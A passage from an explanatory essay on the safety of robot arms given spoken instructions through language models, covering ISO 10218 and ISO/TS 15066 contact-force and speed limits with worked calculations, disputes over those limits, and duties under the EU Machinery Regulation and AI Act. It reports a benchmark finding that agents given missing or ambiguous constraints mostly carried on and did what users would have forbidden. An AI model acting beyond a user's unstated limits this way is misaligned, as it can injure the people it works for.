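These participants were not typical lay users. They worked with AI every day and could program, so general technical skill evidently isn't enough. Claude had written much of the program that controlled the robot, and the team with Claude produced about nine times as much code as the team without it. Participants on both teams suspected that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the software library. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether a poorer grasp of the software contributed to the near miss, and one incident in a one-day trial can't show how common such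 incidents are.

Models now do most of this work. In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 programmed the robot with no human help beyond plugging in a laptop, entering the first prompt and approving commands. In under ten minutes, it completed four tasks that had taken the earlier Claude-assisted team about three hours. The person approving commands still has to notice that five seconds is too long for this room, and now has to do it much faster.

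### The case for short instructions

One can object that the worker did nothing wrong, since people have good reason to prefer short, efficient instructions. Suppose she added one limit of each kind: "Move no faster than 250 mm/s near me, stay below my shoulders, turn the sharp edge away from me, stop if anyone walks up, and leave nothing on the floor." That adds 30 words to her twelve and still doesn't set a grip force or define "near". She would soon fetch the brackets herself if she had to repeat all this for every delivery.

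Xu and Wu conclude that robots should adapt to the way people communicate, rather than the reverse. Current robots are far from able to do this. The best of the three motion-generating models they tested completed 38% of 120 simulated tasks when the instruction spelled out every step, and 22.8% when it gave only the user's purpose but still named the objects. Users can see these failures, because the banana doesn't end up in the bowl. But a missing speed limit may not affect the result, so the worker may get her brackets many times before anyone notices that the limit is missing.

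On this view, the fault lies with systems that assume anything the user didn't forbid is allowed. Huang and colleagues found support for this when they ran five models in four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the completion rate dropped by 57 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, the agents mostly carried on and did what the user would have forbidden, so the completion rate dropped by only 2 points but the share of runs that respected the constraints dropped by 73 points.

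Part of that drop occurs because agents are scored on rules that nobody had told them, so it would be unfair to call it disobedience. But an arm that breaks a rule the worker forgot to mention can injure her just as badly. Huang and colleagues divide the responsibility. They advise users to state their constraints and want developers to make agent software ask before any action that depends on an unsettled requirement.

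There is also some reason to think that users can supply safety constraints themselves. *From Words to Safety* (2025), which concerns mobile robots, argues that non-technical people naturally express safety constraints in language, particularly those that depend on the situation or on personal preference. This is more plausible for exclusions, since people need no training to say "stay away from my face", than for numerical limits, where "gently" is about as precise as most people can be.

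A system also can't treat everything the worker leaves unsaid as forbidden. She never said how fast the arm may move, so an arm that did only what she had expressly allowed would not move at all. A cautious default can limit speed and force without any effort from her, and the objection is right that she shouldn't have to supply the figures. But no default speed will turn the sharp edge away from her palm, so either the system has to detect the edge or she has to mention it.

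## The force, speed and distance limits in the standards

A complete safety constraint, unlike a word such as "gently", includes a quantity such as force, a maximum with a unit, the body part and kind of contact it applies to, and a way of measuring it. For example, the standards limit the force of a robot bumping into someone's chest to 280 newtons (N), about the weight of 28 kg, when the person is free to recoil. Someone still has to convert that force into a speed before it can go into a program.

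According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), safety measures must either prevent collisions or keep their force and pressure below set limits. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps its force and pressure. Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing or stopping the robot before a person comes within a calculated distance.

### Three documents and their status

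Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the application an integrator builds with it. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, replacing the 2011 editions. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification, a kind of document ISO uses for subjects still under development. ISO published it as *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) to supplement the 2011 editions with guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. According to a note in it, the force and power values "are expected to evolve in future editions".

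Most of the specification's requirements are now in Part 2, and those for the robot itself are in Part 1. ISO had planned this by December 2020, when its draft of Part 2, *Robotics* (2020), included the material. The specification described four ways for people and robots to work together: a monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The 2025 edition keeps the last three under collaborative applications and lists the monitored standstill among the general safety functions.

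The separation distance is now in Annex L of Part 2, which ISO labels "normative", meaning it is part of the requirements. The contact limits are in Annex M, which ISO labels "informative", meaning it is guidance. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the contact limits were carried over to Annex M unchanged, so the same numbers apply whichever document an integrator uses.

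ISO/TS 15066 is still current, although it largely duplicates Part 2. ISO confirmed it in 2022 but has listed it as "to be revised" since June 2025. Zanella and colleagues expect the revision to keep the number. Since February 2025, ISO has listed *Robotics*, a proposal for a full international standard under the same number, as abandoned (status code 00.98).

### Limits for each part of the body

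The contact limits come from a table by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) prints the table and notes that ISO/TS 15066 adopted it. The table divides the body into 29 spots in 12 regions. The selection below adds each region's stiffness and effective mass, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces from ISO/TS 15066.

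| Body region | Force limit, clamping (N) | Pressure limit, clamping (N/cm²) | Limits for a brief blow | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | No higher | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | No higher | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | Double | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | Double | 10 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | Double | 75 | 0.6 |
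| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | Double | 50 | 75 |

The specification calls lasting contact "quasi-static" and brief contact "transient". The dividing line is usually half a second. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group, compares quasi-static contact to clamping, as when a robot traps a hand, and transient contact to a bump or knock. People tolerate more force in a short blow, so the limits for transient contact are twice as high, except for the head and face.

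An application fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. The pressure limit protects against edges and corners, which concentrate a modest force on a small patch of skin. DGUV explains that the force limit is still necessary for broad or padded surfaces, because a soft blow can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. For a brief blow to the breastbone, the limits are 280 N and 240 N/cm², so the pressure limit is stricter for contact areas below about 1.2 cm² and the force limit is stricter above that.

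### From an allowed force to an allowed speed

A robot program contains speeds, but the force of a collision also depends on what the arm hits. The specification connects the two with this formula:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

where

1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R  and  m_R = M/2 + m_L

- v_max is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
- F_max is the force limit for the body region, in newtons.
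- k is the stiffness of the body region, in newtons per metre.
- μ is the "reduced mass", which combines the masses of the robot and the body part, in kilograms.
- m_H is the effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision.
- m_R is the effective mass of the robot.
- M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts.
- m_L is the mass of the load, including the gripper and the workpiece.

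Zanella and colleagues derive the formula by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot arrives at speed v, the body part is at rest, and the spring represents the flesh. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. By then the two masses have together lost kinetic energy of ½μv², all of which is stored in the spring. A spring pushing with force F stores energy of F²/2k, so setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the formula. Whether the robot then bounces off doesn't affect the result, because the force has already peaked.

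Suppose the moving parts of the worker's robot arm have a mass of 20 kg, and the gripper and bracket together have a mass of 3 kg. The robot's effective mass is then 20/2 + 3 = 13 kg. With 40 kg for the chest, the reduced mass is 9.8 kg. The chest's stiffness is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, so √(μk) is about 495. If the arm hits her chest with a flat, blunt surface, the force limit is 280 N, and the highest permitted speed is 280/495 = 0.57 m/s.

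Now suppose she gives the same twelve-word instruction, but a narrow edge of the bracket hits her first, over an area of 0.5 cm². The pressure limit of 240 N/cm² allows only 120 N on that patch, so the speed limit falls to 120/495 = 0.24 m/s, less than half its previous value. Even 250 mm/s, the traditional cap for manual teaching, is slightly too fast. The real limit is probably lower, because this calculation spreads the force evenly over the patch, while the limit in the table is for the peak pressure.

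The invented program for the bracket request moved the arm to the handover point at 1.0 m/s. At that speed, the formula predicts a peak force of about 495 N on her chest, which is 77% over the limit. With the same arm and load, the speed limits for other parts of her body are very different.

| What the arm hits | Allowed force | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil, blunt surface | 280 N | 0.57 m/s |
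| Chest, free to recoil, edge of 0.5 cm² | 120 N | 0.24 m/s |
| Hand, free to recoil, blunt surface | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand trapped against the bench, blunt surface | 140 N | 0.14 m/s |
| Face, blunt surface | 65 N | 0.13 m/s |

The arm may move quickly near a hand in open space, because the hand is light and gets knocked aside. A hand trapped against the bench cannot move away, so the permitted speed falls by about 90%. Someone who reviewed the program by looking for high speeds would pick the handover in line 7, which is within the limit for a free hand. They would miss the descent into the bin in line 4, which looks cautious at 0.2 m/s but is too fast for a trapped hand.

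A single default speed would have to be slow enough to be safe if the robot hit someone's face. For a Franka Emika arm with no tool or load, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of about 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the robot could also trap someone. At 0.10 m/s, the worker would wait ten seconds for a bracket from a bin one metre away. They estimate that an arm could move more than ten times as fast if it were known that it could hit only less sensitive parts of the body and couldn't trap them.

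In practice, integrators try to keep the arm away from the worker's head. DGUV wants the layout to exclude any contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and says the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. The usable speed therefore depends on a second constraint, a forbidden zone, and is safe only while the worker's head stays out of the arm's reach.

### Measuring the contact

The formula gives an estimate, and DGUV expects someone to measure the contacts the risk assessment identifies as possible. The robot arm strikes a fixed device containing a spring chosen for the body region, while sensors record force and pressure. If either is too high, the integrator lowers the robot's limits or changes the design, for example by adding padding or using a gripper with larger surfaces.

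When measuring contact forces, the tester must ignore any speed or force limit that isn't a safety function. Even if a generated program sets a low speed, the tester has to assume the highest speed the safety functions allow. DGUV also says contact forces can change when the program or parts change, and recommends measuring again after a program change. That is reasonable when programs change a few times a year, but impractical for an arm that gets a new program with every spoken request. For such an arm, the original measurement has to cover the worst case that any program could produce.

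The formula and the measurements can agree quite well. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares the two for a UR10e arm from Universal Robots. At one contact point, the formula gave a speed limit of 0.26 m/s. Without padding, the measured safe speed was 0.3 m/s under one of the robot's safety settings and 0.25 m/s under another. With a touch-sensitive skin connected to the emergency stop, the measured safe speed rose to 0.5 m/s.

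### How far away the robot has to stop

Speed and separation monitoring requires enough distance for the robot to stop before the person can reach it. The protective distance S is a sum:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for the person's reach, since a scanner may detect her body when her hand is already closer to the robot. Z allows for errors in measuring where she and the robot are. If the system doesn't measure her speed, she is usually assumed to walk straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

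Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes steadily and stops from 1.0 m/s in another 0.3 seconds. The reach allowance is 0.85 m and the measurement allowance is 0.10 m. Apart from the walking speed, these values are illustrative.

| Part of the distance | Arm moving at 1.0 m/s | Arm moving at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel (S_h) | 0.64 m | 0.28 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting (S_r) | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
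| Robot's travel while braking (S_s) | 0.15 m | 0.009 m |
| Reach (C) | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Measurement error (Z) | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total (S) | 1.84 m | 1.26 m |

Cutting the arm's speed by three-quarters shortens the required distance by less than a third, because the allowances for reach and error stay the same. If the worker sits a metre from the arm, it is not allowed to move at all, even at the lower speed. A sensor that detects hands as well as bodies can justify a smaller reach allowance, but a handover always ends with no distance between the person and the load, so the arm has to stand still while she takes the bracket or switch to power and force limiting. Distance monitoring is better suited to a robot that people approach only occasionally.

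The programmed speed also affects whether an existing scanner setting is adequate. If an integrator set the scanner for an arm moving at 0.25 m/s and a new program moves it at 1.0 m/s, a person will be 58 cm too close to the arm when the scanner signals a stop, unless the safety controller caps the speed.

### Where the contact limits come from

The pressure limits, the force limits and the doubling for brief blows have separate origins. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a probe against 100 volunteers until the pressure became painful. The limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below that pressure. A robot that stays within the limits can therefore still hurt someone.

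The force limits come from a review of 180 publications. According to DGUV, they are thresholds for injuries below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the level for minor injuries. The doubling of the limits for brief blows also comes from earlier publications, which reported factors of at least two. DGUV considered both the limits and the doubling sufficiently conservative but said more research was under way.

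The Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, did much of that research between 2015 and 2019. The final report, *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), describes how volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they couldn't tense their muscles before a blow. The researchers used a hand-cranked rod for clamping and a pendulum for impacts, and raised the load until the volunteer reported slight pain. They did not test the neck muscle, because a blow there could make someone lose consciousness, and estimated its limits from those of the jaw muscle.

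### Disputes over the numbers

Behrens and Pliske reject the Mainz pressure limits. They tested a control group with the same type of device and found pain at much lower pressures for most parts of the body. For clamping, they propose 70 N/cm² instead of 120 at the breastbone and 40 instead of 140 at the abdominal muscle. The forces in the two studies differed much less, so greater sensitivity in one group of volunteers is a less likely explanation for the gap in pressures. A 2019 South Korean study produced results similar to those of Behrens and Pliske. The Mainz group was larger, but two independent studies contradict its pressure limits for the trunk, which look too high.

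For a brief blow to the breastbone, Behrens and Pliske propose limits of 110 N and 90 N/cm², compared with the current 280 N and 240 N/cm². Using the proposed values in the formula would reduce the bracket's allowed speed from 0.57 to 0.22 m/s for the blunt surface, and from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s for the narrow edge. The force limits differ partly because the current one aims to prevent injury, while the proposed one marks the start of pain. Not all of the proposed limits are stricter. For a brief blow to the fingertip of the dominant hand, the limit would rise from 280 N to 450 N.

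These new speeds are only a rough guide, because the stiffness values in the formula are also in doubt. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, point out that these values came from publications and nobody had verified them by experiment. They warn that tests combining the new limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger workers. They also say the existing limits were never tested on people. This is fair for the force limits but overlooks the Mainz experiments. In a guideline on converting measurements, DGUV (2022) acknowledges that the springs in measuring devices sometimes differ in stiffness from the body regions they represent.

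The 2025 edition kept the 2016 values, even though Behrens and Pliske had recommended replacing them more than five years earlier. The pending revision of ISO/TS 15066 is an opportunity to reconsider them. ISO has also drafted a technical report, *Safety of machinery* (2025), on contact limits for machinery in general.

Another dispute concerns what counts as brief contact. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found two conflicting definitions of quasi-static contact in ISO/TS 15066. The first is contact with a body part that cannot move away. The second, later in the specification, adds that the force must last for an extended time. Many modern robot arms back off as soon as they detect a collision. If such an arm pins a worker's hand to the bench for a fifth of a second, the contact is quasi-static under the first definition but not the second. Two competent assessors could therefore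 apply different limits, 140 N and 280 N, to the same event.

Zanella and colleagues read the specification as also applying the formula to clamped contact, with the lower force limit but the ordinary mass of the body part. They object that a trapped hand cannot recoil and should count as immovable. For the hand and arm in the example, that change lowers the permitted speed from 0.68 m/s to 0.14 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues find no formula for clamped contact in the specification and conclude that the force has to be measured. On either reading, the 0.68 m/s figure is unsuitable where the arm could trap a hand.

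The rule for the robot's mass, half the moving mass plus the load, is also crude, because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues calculated the effective mass across the workspace of the Franka arm and found that the rule generally gives lower speeds than necessary, but permits speeds that are too high in postures where the effective mass is higher than the rule assumes. The rule also needs moving-mass figures, which manufacturers don't always publish. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial arms and found reliable manufacturer's figures for only one, the UR10e.

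A larger contact area raises the permitted speed only while pressure is the stricter limit. For a brief blow to the breastbone, force becomes the stricter limit at about 1.2 cm², and beyond that a larger or softer surface doesn't raise the permitted speed any further. This makes Zanella and colleagues' suggestion that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² would allow the robot to move twice as fast less convincing.

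There was also little agreement at first on how to test an application. Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, says that ISO/TS 15066 set limits and calculation methods but didn't specifically explain how to test for them. Denmark proposed ISO/PAS 5672, a separate document on measuring contact forces, and the 2025 edition of Part 2 has its own annex on validation.

### What the contact limits leave out

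The contact limits apply only to blunt contact. Kirschner and colleagues note the specification's instruction to avoid all contact with sharp objects. The 0.24 m/s for the bracket therefore holds only if its narrow edge presses without cutting. Behrens and Pliske call such surfaces "semi-sharp", and their probe had edges rounded to a radius of 2 mm. If the bracket can cut, no speed makes contact acceptable, and someone has to cover the edge, remove it or turn it away from her. DGUV's advice for protecting the head and neck includes turning edges away from the operator while the arm moves.

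Force and pressure limits don't cover heat or poison either. A bolt at 200 °C burns skin at a pressure far below the limit. Other sections of Part 2 deal with temperature and hazardous substances, but the standard excludes the hazards of handling molten metals, acids, bases and radiating materials, so integrators have to find limits for those elsewhere.

A dropped object can also exceed the arm's permitted speed. In the bracket program, the gripper opens 0.30 m above the bench. If the worker fails to catch the bracket, it lands at about 2.4 m/s, however slowly the arm was moving. The gripper must not open until she is holding the bracket, a condition that no table of forces contains.

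The limits also don't cover long or repeated contact. Zanella and colleagues point out that they concern collisions, whereas a person who guides a robot arm or carries a load with it all day may strain muscles and joints without exceeding the limits.

Finally, the standards are written for industrial workplaces and working adults. Part 2 excludes consumer products, healthcare, and places open to the public or to adults who don't work there, so it sets no limits for a home user who gives a robot arm the same request for brackets. It covers an arm mounted on a moving base but not the hazards of the base's own movement, so it would not have given a stopping distance for the robot dog that walked towards the other team's table.

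## Whom the standards and the law make responsible

ISO 10218 makes the robot manufacturer responsible for the safety of the robot (Part 1) and the integrator responsible for the safety of the finished application (Part 2). The integrator also carries out the risk assessment, the documented process of finding hazards, judging how severe and likely the harm is, and choosing measures against it. The Robotic Industries Association's *RIA TR R15.706-2019* (2019), an American technical report on the previous edition, adds a third party, the user, who is responsible for the robot system's safety once it is in use. According to the report, that edition of the standard gave the user no requirements or guidance.

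The word "user" can mislead here because researchers who study end-user programming use it for the person giving the instructions, while ISO uses it for the entity responsible for using the application, which in a factory is normally the employer.

According to *Risk Assessment*, a page from Universal Robots' manual, the integrator must complete a risk assessment before switching the application on for the first time. The assessment must consider every task over the application's lifetime, including teaching and troubleshooting as well as normal operation. The hazards listed in the manual include sharp edges that penetrate skin and objects that fall out of a gripper because of a poor grip, both of which the bracket request could cause.

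### Why only an application can be collaborative

ISO now applies the word "collaborative" only to applications. The safety functions that make collaboration possible may be in the robot, in a separate protective device such as a scanner, or in both. An arm with built-in force limiting therefore supplies some of what a collaborative application needs, but a buyer can't conclude from the arm alone that people may work next to it. John Jakomin of Slip Robotics, which rents out robots, told Manufacturing Dive that the new wording was an "overdue correction".

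The principle is awkward for anyone who reprograms a robot often, because a risk assessment depends on the tool, the workpiece, the program and the surroundings, and a change to any of these can invalidate it. For example, if the integrator assessed an arm that handed the worker foam blocks, the assessment may no longer hold when the arm hands her something else.

| What changes | Example | What the earlier assessment missed |
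|---|---|---|
| Tool | A two-finger gripper replaces a suction cup | The fingers can trap a hand |
| Workpiece | Metal brackets replace foam blocks | A narrow edge concentrates force on a small patch of skin |
| Task program | The handover point moves up to shoulder height | The arm passes close to her face, which tolerates the least force |
| Surroundings | Someone puts a shelf beside the arm | The arm can pin a person against the shelf |

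The worker can make the second and third changes by speaking, without tools, so other people may not notice that the application has changed.

An assessment can remain valid after some changes. If the integrator assumed sharp parts, the highest speed the safety functions allow, and a person anywhere within reach, the assessment would still hold for most new programs, but the arm would have to move very slowly or stop whenever someone came near.

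### Who has assessed a spoken task

Universal Robots' manual states that the user can also be the integrator. Under ISO's definition of the user, this means an employer may take on the integrator's role. It doesn't make an assembly worker responsible for assessing risk just because she asks the robot for a different part.

If the integrator's assessment covered small metal parts handed over at this bench, it already covers her request for brackets. If it covered only foam blocks, her employer has to assess the new task, or pay someone to do it, before the arm moves. But if her employer doesn't know she has changed the task, nobody has assessed it. Plain-language programming makes this much more likely, because its main attraction is that she can change the task without calling anyone.

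Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, says that many companies buy equipment and put it together themselves. Part 2 applies to these companies, although they may think otherwise, because its requirements relate to the integration and not to a specific entity. She works for Universal Robots, and a robot manufacturer has an interest in placing this duty on its customers. But ISO's introduction to Part 2 supports her, since it says that users can take on any of the other stakeholders' roles.

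When a vendor promises "no integrator", as in Koetsier's account of frontline workers programming robots on an iPad, the customer therefore takes on the integrator's role unless the vendor does so by supplying a complete cell for a defined use. A buyer can find out who has the role by asking for the documents that Part 2 entitles the customer to receive from whoever provided the cell. Nelson Shea's list of these includes a handbook that explains the whole cell, its intended use and the limits of its motion. A vendor who can provide only the robot's own manual has left the integration to the buyer.

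A practical reading is that the integrator assesses a range of tasks, since treating each spoken request as a new integration would be unworkable. The range might cover parts up to a certain weight, two named grippers, a fixed area and a top speed that no program can exceed. Requests within the range would be ordinary use, and those outside it would change the application. Part 2 permits this reading because it covers intended use and misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee.

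Noticing when a request leaves the range is difficult. Software can check a weight or a position against a number, but it is harder to check whether a part is sharp, and the worker may be the only one who knows. She is also unlikely to have read the integrator's handbook, so she has to learn the range some other way, such as from a refusal by the software or a list of permitted parts beside the bench.

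### The American rules for users

In October 2025, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade body that absorbed the Robotic Industries Association, released a part of the US robot safety standard written for users, ANSI/A3 R15.06-3-2025. The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026) explains that Parts 1 and 2 adopt the two parts of ISO 10218, while American and Canadian experts developed Part 3 for user requirements that ISO does not cover.

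Part 3 is only about 30 pages long, since the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists 374 pages for Parts 1 and 2 and 403 for the complete document. ANSI's catalogue entry (2025) describes it as guidance for users of industrial robot cells. According to Robotics and Automation News, it covers operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices, because risks often come from how people use, reconfigure or maintain a robot over time.

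For a worker who changes tasks by speaking, the important rules are those on managing change, meaning a procedure by which someone reviews and records a change before it takes effect. There is good reason to think that Part 3 expects one:

- The 2019 technical report on user responsibilities has separate clauses on equipment modifications and on change management, although its contents list gives the latter at most a page and dealings with integrators about three.
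- Roush (2026), in *What Should Quality Professionals Know About the Updated U.S. Robot Safety Standard?*, writes as A3's standards manager that the updated standard encourages companies to keep risk assessments, configuration details and change records.
- ANSI (2026) describes the sister standard for users of mobile robots, R15.08-3, as emphasising management of change for both the application and its operating environment.

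These descriptions don't establish whether a new task program counts as a change, or who has to approve it. An employer who plans to let workers reprogram a robot would need to check both points in the full text, which A3 sells. Software could easily keep the record by storing each request with the program it produced. The review is much harder to fit in, because a procedure designed for a new gripper or a moved fence may take days, while a spoken request takes seconds.

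### Homes, care and places open to the public

ISO 10218 doesn't cover many of the settings where non-experts are likely to want a robot. It does cover workplaces including laboratories, warehouses, pharmaceutical plants and factories, according to ISO. Laboratory automation doesn't count as medical use, so the standard can apply when a biologist asks a robot arm to pour a growth medium.

Besides consumer products and healthcare, ISO excludes service robots that the public can access, aids for people with physical impairments, and robots that lift or transport people. Part 2 also doesn't cover the hazards of food processing or uses with hygiene requirements. An arm that cooks in a restaurant kitchen may therefore be partly covered, while an arm that feeds a disabled person at home is entirely outside the standard.

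A different standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. Its 2014 edition deals with mobile servants, which travel and handle objects, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. An arm bolted to a kitchen worktop fits these categories less well than a wheeled robot that fetches a glass of water, because the arm doesn't travel. A home also has no employer and usually no integrator, so either the manufacturer has to assess the tasks before selling the robot or the householder has to judge them alone.

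### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs new machines. A machine that conforms to a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

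The regulation treats the maker of machinery much as ISO treats the integrator. A company counts as a manufacturer if it makes machinery and either sells it under its own name or puts it into service for its own use. Under that wording, an employer who buys a robot arm, fits a gripper and installs it at a bench is the manufacturer of the resulting machine. The employer must then carry out the risk assessment, prepare technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. Meeting these duties can be expensive for a customer who was promised that no integrator was needed.

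The robot's maker has narrower duties if the robot is partly completed machinery, meaning it can't perform a specific application on its own. The maker has to supply assembly instructions and meet the relevant safety requirements, except those that can be met only once someone has built the robot into a machine.

Several of the regulation's safety requirements bear directly on spoken programming, although its drafters wrote them for machinery in general:

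| Requirement | What it could mean at the worker's bench |
|---|---|
| Design hazards out first, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about what remains | A manual that tells her to state a safe speed can't replace a limit that the manufacturer could have built in |
| The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor operators may change settings where this could be dangerous | Neither she nor the language model may raise those limits to get the brackets faster |
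| If one control device can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation | A microphone can trigger almost any action, so the software should show what it understood |
| A piece held by the machine must not fall or be ejected | The gripper may not simply open after one second |

The third requirement is perhaps the most useful for plain-language programming, if a microphone counts as a control device. "Where necessary" lets the manufacturer decide, to some extent, when to ask. The worker would also have to understand the display, which would be difficult if it showed her a page of Python.

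The regulation has further rules for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that works with varying levels of autonomy. The machinery's control system must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space. This requirement suits a robot with a fixed job better than one whose user defines the task by speaking. A manufacturer would have to define the task broadly, for example as moving parts of certain kinds between certain places, and then keep every generated program within that definition.

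It is also unclear which language models count as "self-evolving", because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include the term. A model that stays the same after installation arguably doesn't evolve. The term better fits a system that adds its own successful code to its action library, like the one Fu and colleagues built. In either case, the manufacturer has to include in its assessment the hazards from any intended evolution that it can foresee when selling the machine.

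Only a small group of products requires independent checks. An outside body must take part in the conformity assessment if a safety component uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to ensure a safety function. The same applies to such systems embedded in a machine. Most other machinery needs only the manufacturer's own assessment. A learned system that decides when the arm must stop for a person could therefore need outside approval, while a language model that only writes task programs would not, even though a bad task program can create the danger that the stopping system has to protect the person from.

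### Could a spoken request make someone a manufacturer?

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected part. The European Union defines this as a physical or digital change, made after the machine's sale or first use, that meets all of the following conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
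2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The new risk requires either guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

The word "digital" means that a software change alone can qualify. But the last condition excludes many dangerous changes, as some requests at the worker's bench show. These examples again assume that the manufacturer's instructions allow only foam blocks handed over at the bench.

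| What she asks for | Foreseen? | What the new risk requires | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same foam blocks in a different order | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Metal brackets with a sharp edge | No | A plastic cap over each edge | No, although the risk has increased |
| Foam blocks delivered across a walkway | No | A scanner, and changes to the safety control system so that the arm responds to it | Probably |
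| A part so heavy that the robot's stand could tip over | No | Anchoring the stand to the floor | Probably |

The definition depends on what the change requires, whether or not anyone installs it. If she sends the arm across the walkway and nobody adds a scanner, the modification is still substantial, and the machine now lacks a safeguard it needs.

A change made in plain language could in principle make someone the robot's new manufacturer, though most requests wouldn't. If a worker makes the change, the new manufacturer would normally be her employer, because she acts on its behalf. The regulation isn't explicit about this. It refers to any "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and exempts only non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. A householder whose instructions make their own robot dangerous is therefore exempt, but someone who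 does the same at work can't rely on that exemption.

Advisers differ in how broadly they describe the definition. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* welcomes it as clearer than the old directive, which left national bodies, manufacturers, integrators and safety experts to judge which changes called for a new CE marking. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, tells customers that they become the manufacturer after a substantial modification "like swapping out the control system, adding new automation, or upgrading safety functions". That list is a useful warning, but it is broader than the legal definition. New automation that the original manufacturer planned for is not a substantial modification, and neither is a safety upgrade that creates no hazard and increases no risk.

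It is debatable whether giving a robot a new task program by speech modifies the machine. An employer could say that robots are sold to be reprogrammed, so giving one a new task is just using it. A regulator could reply that ISO counts the task program as part of the application and that the EU's definition explicitly includes digital changes. The employer has the better argument for tasks within the intended use that the instructions describe, and the regulator has the better argument for tasks outside it.

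What the manufacturer foresaw is equally open to argument. A vendor who advertises that anyone can give the robot any job will find it hard to claim later that it didn't foresee an unusual one. The advertisement lets the customer argue that the manufacturer planned for the change, and it widens the vendor's own risk assessment. Vendors therefore have a legal reason to describe the permitted tasks narrowly, even though a broad description helps them sell robots. An employer that built the machine for its own use is already the manufacturer, so what matters is what the employer itself foresaw, which gives it a good reason to write down the permitted tasks.

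Importers and distributors take on the manufacturer's duties more easily than users do, because any modification that might affect a product's compliance is enough, whether or not the product then needs a new guard. A dealer who adds a conversational interface to a robot arm before selling it therefore has more reason for caution than a factory that adds the same interface to an arm it already owns.

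### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on "high-risk" AI systems. Until July 2026, the Act was set to apply those rules directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a separate list of products that are exempt from direct application of most of the high-risk rules. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For more than 18 months after January 2027, new machines may therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements but not yet the additional ones for high-risk AI.

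In the meantime, manufacturers have to assess the risks of the AI they install. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base the assessment on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability. For a robot that takes spoken commands, this would plausibly include published research on what untrained people leave out when they give instructions.

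The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the explanatory part of the amending regulation, systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function.

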